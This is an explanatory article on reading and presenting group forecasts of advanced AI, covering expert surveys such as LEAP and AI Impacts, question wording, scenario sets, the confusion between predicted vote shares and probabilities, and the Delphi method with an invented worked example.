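# Presenting Group Forecasts of Advanced AI Together with Their Scenario Assumptions

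## What a group forecast of advanced AI contains and what a single number leaves out

A group forecast of advanced AI is one estimate computed from the separate estimates of many people, most often of the year when machines will match or exceed humans at most cognitive work. This level of ability is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though surveys define it differently. Research institutes ask panels of experts, a few websites collect answers from anyone, and small teams publish their own estimates and revise them every few months. The public usually sees only a single year or percentage.

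Forecasts available in 2026 gave different years for the arrival of advanced AI. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey repeated in waves since 2025, gave a middle estimate of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Machine-learning researchers in the long-running survey by the research group AI Impacts gave 2042, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus was 2033 in February, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, and October 2032 in the site's own question list of late July. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave 2027. In an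 October survey by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% of 103 AI researchers thought AGI already existed, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Who answered, and when | Year | What happens in that year | How the answers became one | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 2050 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | Median | AGI comes before 2100 |
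| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | A curve fitted to each person's answers, then the curves combined (method of earlier rounds) | Science continues undisrupted (wording of 2023) |
| Nearly 2,000 responses on Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | An AI system meets a four-part test that includes robotics | The site's running aggregate | None |
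| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | 2027 | An AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | None: the authors all call 2027 likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Subtracting one of these years from another is not useful, because the rows differ in every column. The years do not even get later as the events get harder. In most respects, the researchers in the second row judged a harder event than the LEAP experts did: AI doing every task, including physical work, more cheaply than people. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people. Yet the researchers' year is eight years earlier than LEAP's, and the Metaculus year is earlier still, although its test includes robotics. LEAP's condition does not explain the gap. Its year of 2050 covers only futures in which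 AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely, and including the other futures would make the year later.

The last row is hardly a group forecast. It reports the views of six colleagues, and their headline milestone has changed within the year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) led with the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is a lower bar than replacing all the researchers. Anyone comparing the team's forecasts across updates first needs to check that the milestone is the same.

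### Reading one forecaster's answer

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These probabilities are degrees of belief, not frequencies calculated from past cases.

Together his three pairs sketch a distribution, which is the full account of how he divides his belief over the years. He puts a quarter on the years up to 2027, a quarter on 2027 to 2034, a quarter on 2034 to 2045, and the last quarter on later or never. A quantile is the year below which a stated share of that belief lies, so 2027 is his 25% quantile. The 50% quantile, 2034, is called the median and tends to be the number in headlines.

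The median need not be the most likely year. Alexander puts a quarter of his belief on the seven years before 2034 and another quarter on the eleven years after it, so a year just before the median gets a larger share on average than a year just after. AI 2027, a narrative of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, took its date from the year its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered most likely. His median by then was 2028, and other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, as Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When the group later published new medians, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent compared them with the earlier figures for the most likely year and so overstated the change, according to a summary of the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts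 have changed since AI 2027*.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of what then happens, over many questions. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of fifty events, about ten of them occur. Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI in the 2030s and 2040s this way, so evidence about forecasters' skill has to come from smaller questions with earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives one example. The median LEAP expert had predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and the institute concluded from results soon afterwards that this expert was substantially underestimating progress. A single miss like this suggests that the panel may misjudge the pace of change, but it cannot establish whether the panel's probabilities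 are well calibrated.

Alexander's 2034 is an unconditional forecast, an all-things-considered estimate with no assumption attached. A conditional forecast estimates an outcome on the assumption that a stated event or scenario occurs. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk under two assumptions: that present trends continue, and that organizations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against the risks. If trends continue, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. With the efforts in place, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance, according to MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Blending the two sets of answers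 would have hidden how much difference the experts expected the efforts to make, which might be what a minister most wants to know.

Each of those assumptions is a scenario, a described course of events. Scenarios are also used for planning. In AI 2040, a later narrative from the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the narrative "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the year is not a forecast, though it looks like one in a headline.

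A rationale is a forecaster's written reasons for an estimate. Alexander's reasons include an argument for earlier dates (AI that speeds up AI research) and several for later ones, including a shortage of computing power around 2028. Panels produce a large volume of rationales. LEAP's experts wrote more than 460,000 words of them in the first three waves, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

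### Where the spread comes from

The spread in a group forecast can come from each forecaster's uncertainty or from disagreement between forecasters. Alexander's own 25% and 75% quantiles, for example, are eighteen years apart. A headline median doesn't show which source accounts for a panel's spread.

Suppose each of ten panelists gives a median of 2045 for the arrival of AGI, with a quarter of the probability before 2035 and a quarter after 2060. On a second panel, five people are nearly certain of 2030 and five are nearly certain of 2060. The second panel's median, taken as the midpoint of the two central answers, is also 2045, so both panels can publish the same year even though nobody on the second expects AGI anywhere near it. At least half of the second panel is badly wrong, so it is worth finding out what its members disagree about. Members of the first panel have little to argue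 over and can mostly wait for evidence.

Real panels have both kinds of spread. AI Impacts plotted individual respondents' forecasts from its 2023 survey as thin lines beside the aggregate, and they differed widely. In the December 2024 round, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of that question, 26% of respondents gave at least 25%, as Portfolio reports. Careful definitions will not remove this disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

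Some of the apparent spread, though, arises because people read the question differently, not because they disagree about the future. Alexander's 2034 is the year when AI *could* do most knowledge work. He gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within the following ten years. A reader who takes "AGI by 2034" to mean that AI will have replaced most office workers by then has mistaken a forecast of capability for a forecast of use. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets.

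Forecasters can misread one another too. The AI Futures forecasters conceded in August that they had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. Lifland and colleagues wrote that every forecast from then on would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. If three professional forecasters can work for months on different versions of their own question, several hundred strangers on a panel can surely answer different versions of theirs.

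Publishers of forecasts make the same kind of mistake. LEAP's organizers asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert answered 23%. The report at first presented that figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after readers criticized it, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can differ widely. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23% to LEAP's question and still give rapid progress a probability of zero.

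### What belongs beside the number

A reader who means to use a group forecast needs six things along with it.

1. The event, in the words the forecasters saw. Even a careful publisher can muddle this. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary sets the bar for AGI at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote to the same summary sets it at top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Those are different machines, and the second could arrive years after the first.

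2. The panel, and the date on which it answered. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard answered nearly the same extinction question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The researchers' median was 5%; the audience's lay between 40% and 60%. Small changes of wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of that, but an audience that chose to come to a talk on the subject probably explains a good deal more. Expert panels have a milder form of the problem. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the December 2024 survey responded, staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, and the answers were more than 18 months old on publication.

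3. The aggregation rule, the formula that turns many estimates into one. If three forecasters give 2028, 2035 and 2080, the median is 2035 and the mean is about 2048. Some publishers state their rule in a few words. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group forecast is simply the median of each forecaster's median. Others need more steps. As Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains, the AI Impacts results depend on fitting a continuous curve to each respondent's few answers and then on combining the curves, and both steps call for judgment.

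4. The conditions. The AI Futures authors' 2027 holds only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A reader who thinks governments or companies will do so has to expect a later year, and can accept every other step of the authors' reasoning while doing it.

5. The spread, with a word on which spread it is. LEAP's median of 2050 comes with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's summary leaves it unclear whether those 26 years describe the doubt of a typical expert or the distance between experts, and on the two imaginary panels above that was the whole difference.

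6. The reasons. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures authors, gave even odds that AI would replace a company's human researchers before 2029; by November all of the authors thought it likely in 2027. The largest single cause, Lifland and colleagues write, was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years. A reader who knows this can go and look at the report, and will find that Anthropic redacted its most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reacting to the same report, still puts the 2027 milestone somewhat below 50% in Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He thinks that many of those now revising their dates should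 have done so months earlier, on what the companies had already disclosed.

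## Defining the event and writing the scenarios

Two people can agree about everything AI does in 2035 and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define AGI differently. Before a panel can forecast such an event, someone has to specify whether the machines must be able to do the work or must actually be doing it, how much they may cost, how often they may fail, the deadline, and who will decide whether the event happened. Forecasters call the rules for deciding whether it happened the resolution criteria.

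### From a phrase to an event

Capability and adoption can be decades apart, so the question writer should first choose which one to ask about. LEAP's organizers covered both for self-driving cars. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, they asked what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2027 and 2030, given an estimated 0.27% in late 2024. The answer depends on licences, fleets, fares and passengers' willingness to ride, as well as on software. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe a future in which robo-taxis can go anywhere a human driver can, which would be true even if only a handful of such cars existed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror.

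The writer also has to specify what share of tasks the machines must be able to do. *Forecasting AI Progress* explains that researchers have used the abbreviation HLMI both for "human-level" machines, which can do almost all economically relevant tasks, and for "high-level" machines, which can do every task. Those two events could be many years apart if the last few tasks are hard to automate. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog similarly complained that a definition of AGI covered "virtually all cognitive tasks" without saying what "virtually" meant.

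LEAP's organizers set the bar for AGI at the 90th percentile of professionals' 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Fixing the year keeps the bar from rising as professionals learn to work with AI. But the definition leaves out up to a tenth of these tasks, which may be the ones employers keep people on to do. Most lawyers could therefore still be employed when AGI in LEAP's sense arrives.

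A definition also needs a cost limit, because an AI that does a day's bookkeeping for $50,000 is only a demonstration. In 2026 LEAP's organizers let AGI cost up to five times as much as human labor, but in a 2025 question about the pace of progress they allowed no more than the salary of a suitable professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". The 2025 wording can be read two ways. If an engineer earns $50 an hour and needs 40 hours for a job that an AI finishes in one, the limit is $2,000 based on the engineer's time and $50 based on the AI's.

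*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about household robots that is a good model for defining reliability. A single robot, already on sale, must do at least four of five chores (the dishwasher, the laundry from hamper to wardrobe, unloading groceries, basic cooking and vacuuming) as well as the median human and in more than 99% of attempts. The paper's question about the reliability of AI in general is much looser. Systems must "generally" do what people ask, avoid "obvious" harms and need little oversight for "most" tasks, so every respondent has to guess how strictly to read those three words.

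Dates are easy to get wrong. "By 2030" can mean the first day of the year or the last. Karger and colleagues describe the state of AI at the end of 2030, then ask forecasters to assume AI reaches that state and predict economic growth from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030. The growth period ends almost a year before the date of the assumption. A forecaster who expects most of the progress to come in the final months has to decide privately how to handle this gap.

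The date of each answer also matters. LEAP's spring wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The organizers gave 1.5 hours as the current record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR raised it to 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8. The median expert forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Anyone who had seen the news and answered in the last three days faced a much easier question than people who answered in April. Recording the date of each answer would let an analyst separate the two groups.

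The last thing to define is who or what will judge the outcome. An outside measurement is best where one exists, but it needs a fallback. For a question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, LEAP's organizers named its maker, Epoch AI, as the source of the result. If Epoch stops reporting, at least three experts from outside the panel will help settle the question. If Epoch changes the problems, the organizers will try to have models tested on the April 2025 version. For the question of whether AI will "substantially assist" in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list in mathematics, a majority of five specialists must agree that the AI's contribution was original and important and that people probably could not have produced it alone. If no credible report of a solution appears, the answer is no.

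Some questions have no such judge. LEAP's panelists also estimated whether, by 2040, AI will matter as much as the credit card, electricity or the rise of humans. The organizers told them that nobody would score the answers, and instead offered ten $200 prizes for the best reasons.

Someone writing a question about advanced AI also has to plan for a future in which the question stops making sense. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% for economic growth if they expected human economic activity to cease, and 0% for unemployment if they expected nobody to be working or looking for work. A forecaster who expects machines to take every job therefore enters the same unemployment rate as one who expects everyone who wants a job to have one. A few such answers won't show in the median, but a researcher studying the extremes would want to check them individually.

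### How much the wording can move the answer

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 AI researchers forecast what looks like the same development, described in two ways. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116. Both forecasts were conditional on science continuing undisrupted.

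An occupation is made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations surprised the survey's authors. The 2022 survey also had a large gap, with corresponding dates of 2060 and 2164. The forecasts were closer at the early end, with researchers giving a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

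One of LEAP's authors thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether a job is only the sum of its tasks. A nurse or a judge is also accountable for mistakes, and few task lists include that. It is just as possible that the word "task" makes people think of something small, while "occupation" makes them think of a colleague. The answers don't show which explanation is right, so a publisher should print both dates, each with its wording. The researchers' newer date of 2042, from the December 2024 round, is a forecast about tasks, and readers who care about jobs should probably expect a much later date.

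The answer format can have an even larger effect. During the dispute over LEAP described below, a critic cited a survey on existential risk that the institute had published in 2023. When respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", next to examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The researchers had changed both the format and the examples, and the examples may have caused much of the difference, though people sometimes attribute all of it to asking for odds. One of LEAP's authors replied that very small probabilities are especially difficult to measure, so the result is weaker evidence about how wording affects other questions. That seems fair. Anyone who repeats the comparison should also say who answered, because people with no practice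 in small probabilities may type 5% to mean "unlikely" when trained forecasters might not.

Background information shown to forecasters is part of a question's wording too. When LEAP's panelists estimated the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the organizers showed them a starting value of 2%. A revision of the underlying study later moved that value to about 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% was therefore nine times the starting value the panelists saw, but it is only a little more than four times the value in the published summary. The organizers explain this in a footnote, and their appendix leaves uncorrected, with a note, a wrong total that panelists saw in a table of blue-collar jobs. Every publisher should likewise preserve what forecasters saw and note any later corrections, because the forecasters were answering the original version.

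The best protection against misreading is to try the question on a few people first and ask what they took it to mean. LEAP's organizers dropped a question about AI tutoring in schools from their analysis because so many respondents had misread it. Karger and colleagues found out too late that one question was about the wealth of the richest "individuals" while its explanatory notes referred to households.

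Even when each definition is precise, a person's forecasts are hard to compare over time if the definition changes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which covers forecasts from 2023 to 2026, warns that the same person often uses different definitions of AGI at different times, and acknowledges being generous about which definitions were similar enough to compare.

### Writing a set of scenarios

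A scenario set divides possible futures into a few groups, so that forecasters can say how likely each group is or what would follow from it. Every possible future must belong to exactly one scenario. The writer also has to explain how to classify futures in which AI advances quickly in some fields and stalls in others. The set must be short enough for a busy person to read and remember.

LEAP's organizers wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030. Karger and colleagues later used almost the same text.

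| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI handles about half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI handles almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human outperforms AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Fast improvements in labs with human assistants, no revolutions | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
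| Novels | A full-length book needs heavy human rewriting | A publisher could release one after normal editing | One AI agent writes a prize-worthy novel |
| Household robots | They make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | They do so in any American home, about as fast as people | They work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

Karger and colleagues list five areas in which the scenarios differ: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. With three levels in each area, there are 243 possible combinations, and the scenarios, taken literally, describe only three of them. The organizers asked which scenario matches best, so that every possible outcome in 2030 falls under one of the scenarios. An outcome in which AI doesn't improve, for example, counts as "slow".

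The organizers foresaw uneven progress. They told panelists that they might expect slow progress in some capabilities and moderate or fast progress in others, and asked them to choose the scenario that fitted their views "in sum". This left panelists to decide how much weight to give each area. Suppose that by 2030 AI outperforms every software engineer but no robot can empty a dishwasher. Two panelists who predicted this can still choose different scenarios, one because they think software drives the economy and the other because they think most work is not software. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents to divide 100 points among the five areas by economic importance, which at least shows how far people's weights differ. A stricter approach would be to fix the weights beforehand, or to base the scenarios on a single measurable quantity, though the latter would describe the world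 less fully.

The other remedy is to add scenarios, but this soon becomes impractical. The LEAP question with its three scenarios already filled about three and a half pages. One LEAP author defended the short set by arguing that more scenarios make a longer survey, and that tired respondents give worse answers.

LEAP's first report summarized its lowest scenario as progress that will "plateau at close-to-current levels". A critic pointed out that the full scenario included household robots, songs as good as a major label's, and AI doing half of all day-long programming jobs. The critic thought the chance of AI doing such things by the end of 2030 was well below 0.1%, and argued that the organizers had made a large advance the minimum and nudged everyone's answers upwards by calling it "slow". The critic also noted that even Metaculus, whose users tend to expect fast progress, had a median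 forecast of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot.

A LEAP author replied that "best match" includes anything slower than the slow scenario, that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this, and that the question was never meant to explore extremes. The author added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The critic's figure for software now looks far too low. METR's tests are not freelance jobs, but in May 2026 a model completed three-hour tasks four times out of five, and such a model is not far from completing half of the eight-hour ones. The question about robots remains open. The critic was still right about the survey's design. If some careful readers believe that the slow scenario has already happened and others find it nearly impossible, they do not share a starting point, and a forecast of "slow" means something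 different from each of them. Another commenter proposed fixing this with a bottom scenario that has no significant improvement since 2025 but possibly wider use, and a separate question about what AI can already do. The organizers had tested a version with a section on current capabilities but left that section out of the final survey, again to keep it short. The label "slow" may also have pushed answers upwards, but this is still a guess. Organizers could test it by giving half of a panel a stagnation scenario and comparing the answers.

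### How a vote share became a probability

LEAP's organizers wanted to be able to score the scenario question later, but no official source will report which scenario occurred. They therefore plan to ask panelists in December 2030 which scenario best matches progress to date. The 2025 panelists were forecasting what share of that vote each scenario would receive. If LEAP no longer exists or has changed substantially by then, the organizers will recruit a panel with the original mix of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists.

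The institute's report, released on November 10, 2025, presented the average forecasts of a vote as chances: 23% that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and 28% that it would most closely mirror the slow one. The institute's online announcement also left out the comparison between scenarios and gave a 23% chance of a rapid scenario. The press repeated the figure in that form. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that the experts give the technology leaders' timeline of rapid progress "only a 23% chance of actually happening". Leaving out the vote and then the comparison probably looked like harmless shortening to the people who did it.

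Critics raised both points online within days. The institute quickly agreed that it should have written "best matching". It took longer to accept that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and one author at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities with the qualifier added. By December 2 the institute had corrected the report and its announcement. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the new wording when he summarized the findings that month.

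A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Take a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, because some judges will always see things differently, and 15% to choose it if it does not. Her expected share is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 8% + 13.5% = 21.5%.

So she should answer 21.5%, and a reader who takes that for her probability of rapid progress more than doubles it.

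Calculating a forecaster's probability of rapid progress from her prediction requires both of her assumptions about the judges. If *s* is the share she predicts, *a* the share she expects when progress is rapid and *b* the share she expects when it is not, her probability is (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). LEAP's average prediction was 23%. If every panelist assumed 80% for *a* and 15% for *b*, their average probability of rapid progress was about 12%. If they all assumed 90% and 5%, it was about 21%, and if they all assumed that the judges never err, it was 23%. LEAP's organizers did not ask for *a* and *b*, so nobody can convert the published figure into a probability of rapid progress.

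Even her 21.5% is right only under one way of scoring. LEAP's organizers penalized the square of the error, which rewards a forecaster for giving the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. If they had penalized the absolute error, her best answer would have been the median outcome, which is 15% because she thinks a 15% share is nine times as likely as an 80% share. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey, and many may not have noticed that the question was about votes at all. At least one superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts, admitted to having misread it. Correcting the report could not change the answers already given, so the 23% still mixes predicted vote shares with numbers that are surely probabilities, in unknown proportions.

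The institute's researchers chose a question that someone will eventually score because it lets them reward accuracy and learn which groups forecast well. They could do neither with a direct question about the pace of progress. They also trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one member's. One researcher argued that even an expert who would call progress rapid whatever happened could usefully predict what his colleagues will say. He also objected that critics were focusing too much on one question when several kinds of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

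The last point is fair, and no critic claimed that the mistake invalidated the report. The argument from scoring is weaker, because it justifies asking about the vote but not leaving out the direct question. One critic suggested asking directly how likely the forecaster thinks each scenario is, then which scenario the panel will probably choose most often, and what share of the panel will choose the right one if it occurs. The first answer tells readers what they want to know, and the organizers can score the other two in 2030.

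A vote also has the weakness that the people who made the forecasts will judge them, which better wording does not fix. A panelist who predicted many votes for "rapid" can add one. The institute requires experts from outside the panel for its FrontierMath fallback, and it could do so here too. The 2026 question about AGI also relies on a vote of LEAP's panelists, and it runs to 2100 even though the organizers planned LEAP as a three-year project.

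Karger and colleagues worded their version better. They asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and give the probability that each scenario "will be the most commonly selected option". They also named two sources of uncertainty, AI's capabilities by then and how much experts would disagree about them.

| Question | The forecaster's answer for "rapid" |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? (how the first LEAP report presented its result) | 10% |
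| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (what LEAP's panelists had to answer) | 21.5% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? (Karger and colleagues) | 10% |

The last answer is again 10% because an 80% share is always the largest of three and a 15% share never is. It would differ from her real belief only if she thought the panel as a whole might choose wrongly. If she saw a 5% risk of that whichever choice was right, she should answer 14%.

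The survey opened in October 2025, a month before the dispute began, so the criticism probably didn't prompt the change. Below their own question, Karger and colleagues still showed respondents the LEAP panel's preliminary averages from the older one: 29.8% slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. They correctly labeled these as predicted shares of votes, but a respondent who is unsure how to divide 100% among the three scenarios may well start from those numbers. The economists in the survey gave the rapid scenario 14% on average. In a caption, Karger and colleagues describe such figures as the likelihood of a scenario "most closely describing the real world in 2030", again leaving out the imagined panel.

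## Collecting estimates and reasons from a panel

Karger and colleagues showed their respondents another panel's averages before asking for estimates. Forecasters can learn a lot from one another, but if they see a group's answer too early, the organizer loses the independent opinions that made the panel worth convening. The Delphi method deals with this by having panelists answer alone, then see the group's answers without names, then answer again.

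### How the Delphi method works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to gather experts' knowledge without having them meet. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described it as a series of in-depth questionnaires "interspersed with controlled opinion feedback". Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explained that when a group meets in person, whoever talks most tends to have the most influence, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Members also tend to give in to the majority, and much of their conversation serves their own interests.

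The classical procedure runs as follows.

1. The organizer recruits the panel and keeps the answers anonymous. A famous professor's guess then carries no more weight than anyone else's, and nobody loses face by changing an answer.

2. Panelists write down which issues they think matter, and the organizer turns their replies into questions with numerical answers. Most organizers now skip this round and write the questions themselves.

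3. Panelists give their estimates. The organizer calculates the median and the two quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles) of the answers.

4. The organizer sends those figures to everyone and invites people whose estimates lie outside the quartiles to defend or reconsider them. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, treats this step as crucial. The feedback is "controlled" because only the organizer decides what passes between panelists.

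5. Panelists estimate again, and the organizer repeats the cycle until the answers settle. The median or mean of the last round is the group forecast.

In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) advise organizers to stop once panelists' answers stop changing, even if the panelists still disagree. They warn against adding rounds to force a consensus on people who have fundamental reasons to differ. They consider three rounds with set questions enough, partly because some panelists drop out after each round. Many organizers instead fix the number of rounds. A review whose abstract appears in *Sample records for delphi consensus study* found 70 Delphi studies that stopped after a specified number of rounds, and only 23 in which reaching consensus played any part in the decision to stop. Researchers reported a consensus in 86 studies, but in only 42 of those had they specified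 in advance how much agreement would count.

The right number of panelists is less clear. Rowe and Wright suggest five to 20, and the experiments they cite found no difference in accuracy among panels of three to 11. But in Dalkey's data, the error of the group median was still falling at 29 people, the largest size he tried. Both findings could hold if each extra person improves accuracy too little for a small experiment to detect. A small panel also makes it practical for everyone to read everyone else's reasons.

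*Forecasting AI Progress* describes an early use of Delphi on AI and shows how the open first round can help set a research agenda. Of 32 invited experts in economics, technological forecasting and related fields, 15 took part. They proposed questions and methods for researchers to prioritize, and the organizers merged overlapping replies and sent back a summary for discussion. Twelve panelists then scored each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The highest priorities included how to check forecasts whose outcomes are still partly unknown and how to make forecasts guide action. The resulting agenda contained no estimate of when anything would happen. The panelists also scored the items only once, so they did not revise estimates after feedback, which is the part of Delphi that experimenters have tested most.

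### An invented question in two rounds

Suppose a test consists of 100 sealed bookkeeping jobs, each one a small company's month-end accounts. An AI system passes if it completes at least 95 of them without an outside auditor sending the work back for an error. An organizer asks seven people in what year an AI system on public sale will first pass, and each person gives a year and a reason.

| Panelist | Round one | Reason, in short | Round two |
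|---|---|---|---|
| AI engineer | 2028 | AI agents already handle simple accounts | 2031 |
| Startup founder | 2029 | Companies will pay well for this, so someone will build it | 2030 |
| Economist | 2031 | The cost of running AI is falling fast | 2037 |
| Computer scientist | 2034 | Small errors add up over a long job | 2036 |
| Accountant | 2038 | Every client keeps records differently | 2038 |
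| Auditor | 2045 | Receipts go missing, and someone has to phone the supplier | 2045 |
| Tax lawyer | 2060 | One error in any of the 100 jobs means failure | 2042 |

The median in round one is 2034, with quartiles of 2029 and 2045. The organizer sends out those three years and all seven reasons, leaving off the first column. The tax lawyer has misread the question, which allows five failures, so the organizer adds a note to everyone restating the rule.

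In round two, the tax lawyer changes their estimate by 18 years. The engineer and the economist had never thought about missing receipts, and both choose later years. The accountant and the auditor see no reason to change their estimates. The new median is 2037, with quartiles of 2031 and 2042.

The tax lawyer's reason showed that he had misunderstood the question, so his first answer was not a forecast of the event the panel was asked about. The auditor's reason gave the other panelists information they lacked. The median moved because the economist's estimate crossed it and the computer scientist's estimate, which had been the median, moved away. If all seven estimates had only moved closer to the original median of 2034, the panel would have looked more united, but the group forecast would not have changed.

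A third round would show whether the answers have settled. The founder's and the auditor's estimates might well remain fifteen years apart, and the organizer should publish that disagreement along with the median.

### Whether the second round makes the forecast better

A simpler alternative to Delphi is to ask people once and average their answers. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments comparing the two. Delphi groups did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured group methods.

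The score of 12 to two somewhat overstates the support for Delphi. In their later chapter, Rowe and Wright explain that only five of the 12 studies reported significant gains over the rounds, and that two of those five may have used the same data. The other seven gave qualified support, finding that Delphi was better more often than not, better by an amount that could be due to chance, or better only under certain conditions. The tally also doesn't show how large the gains were.

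Dalkey's experiments suggest that the gains in accuracy from feedback were modest. His panelists, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated facts they did not know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. They answered again after seeing the median and quartiles. On 220 questions, the group median became more accurate 89 times, less accurate 51 times and stayed the same 80 times, so it improved in about 64% of the cases where it changed. Reconsidering alone does not explain this improvement, because when Dalkey had one group reconsider 20 questions a day later with no feedback, its median improved on nine and got worse on nine.

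Dalkey explained part of the improvement by noting that people who kept their first answers were generally more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true value is 100, three people who keep their answers average 100, and three who change theirs start with an average of 160. The whole group's mean is 130. If the second three move halfway toward 130, their average falls to 145 and the group's mean falls to 122.5. The mean improves without anyone learning anything new about the question, because only the less accurate people moved. People also tended to change more when they were further from the truth, even at the same distance from the median, and he could not say why.

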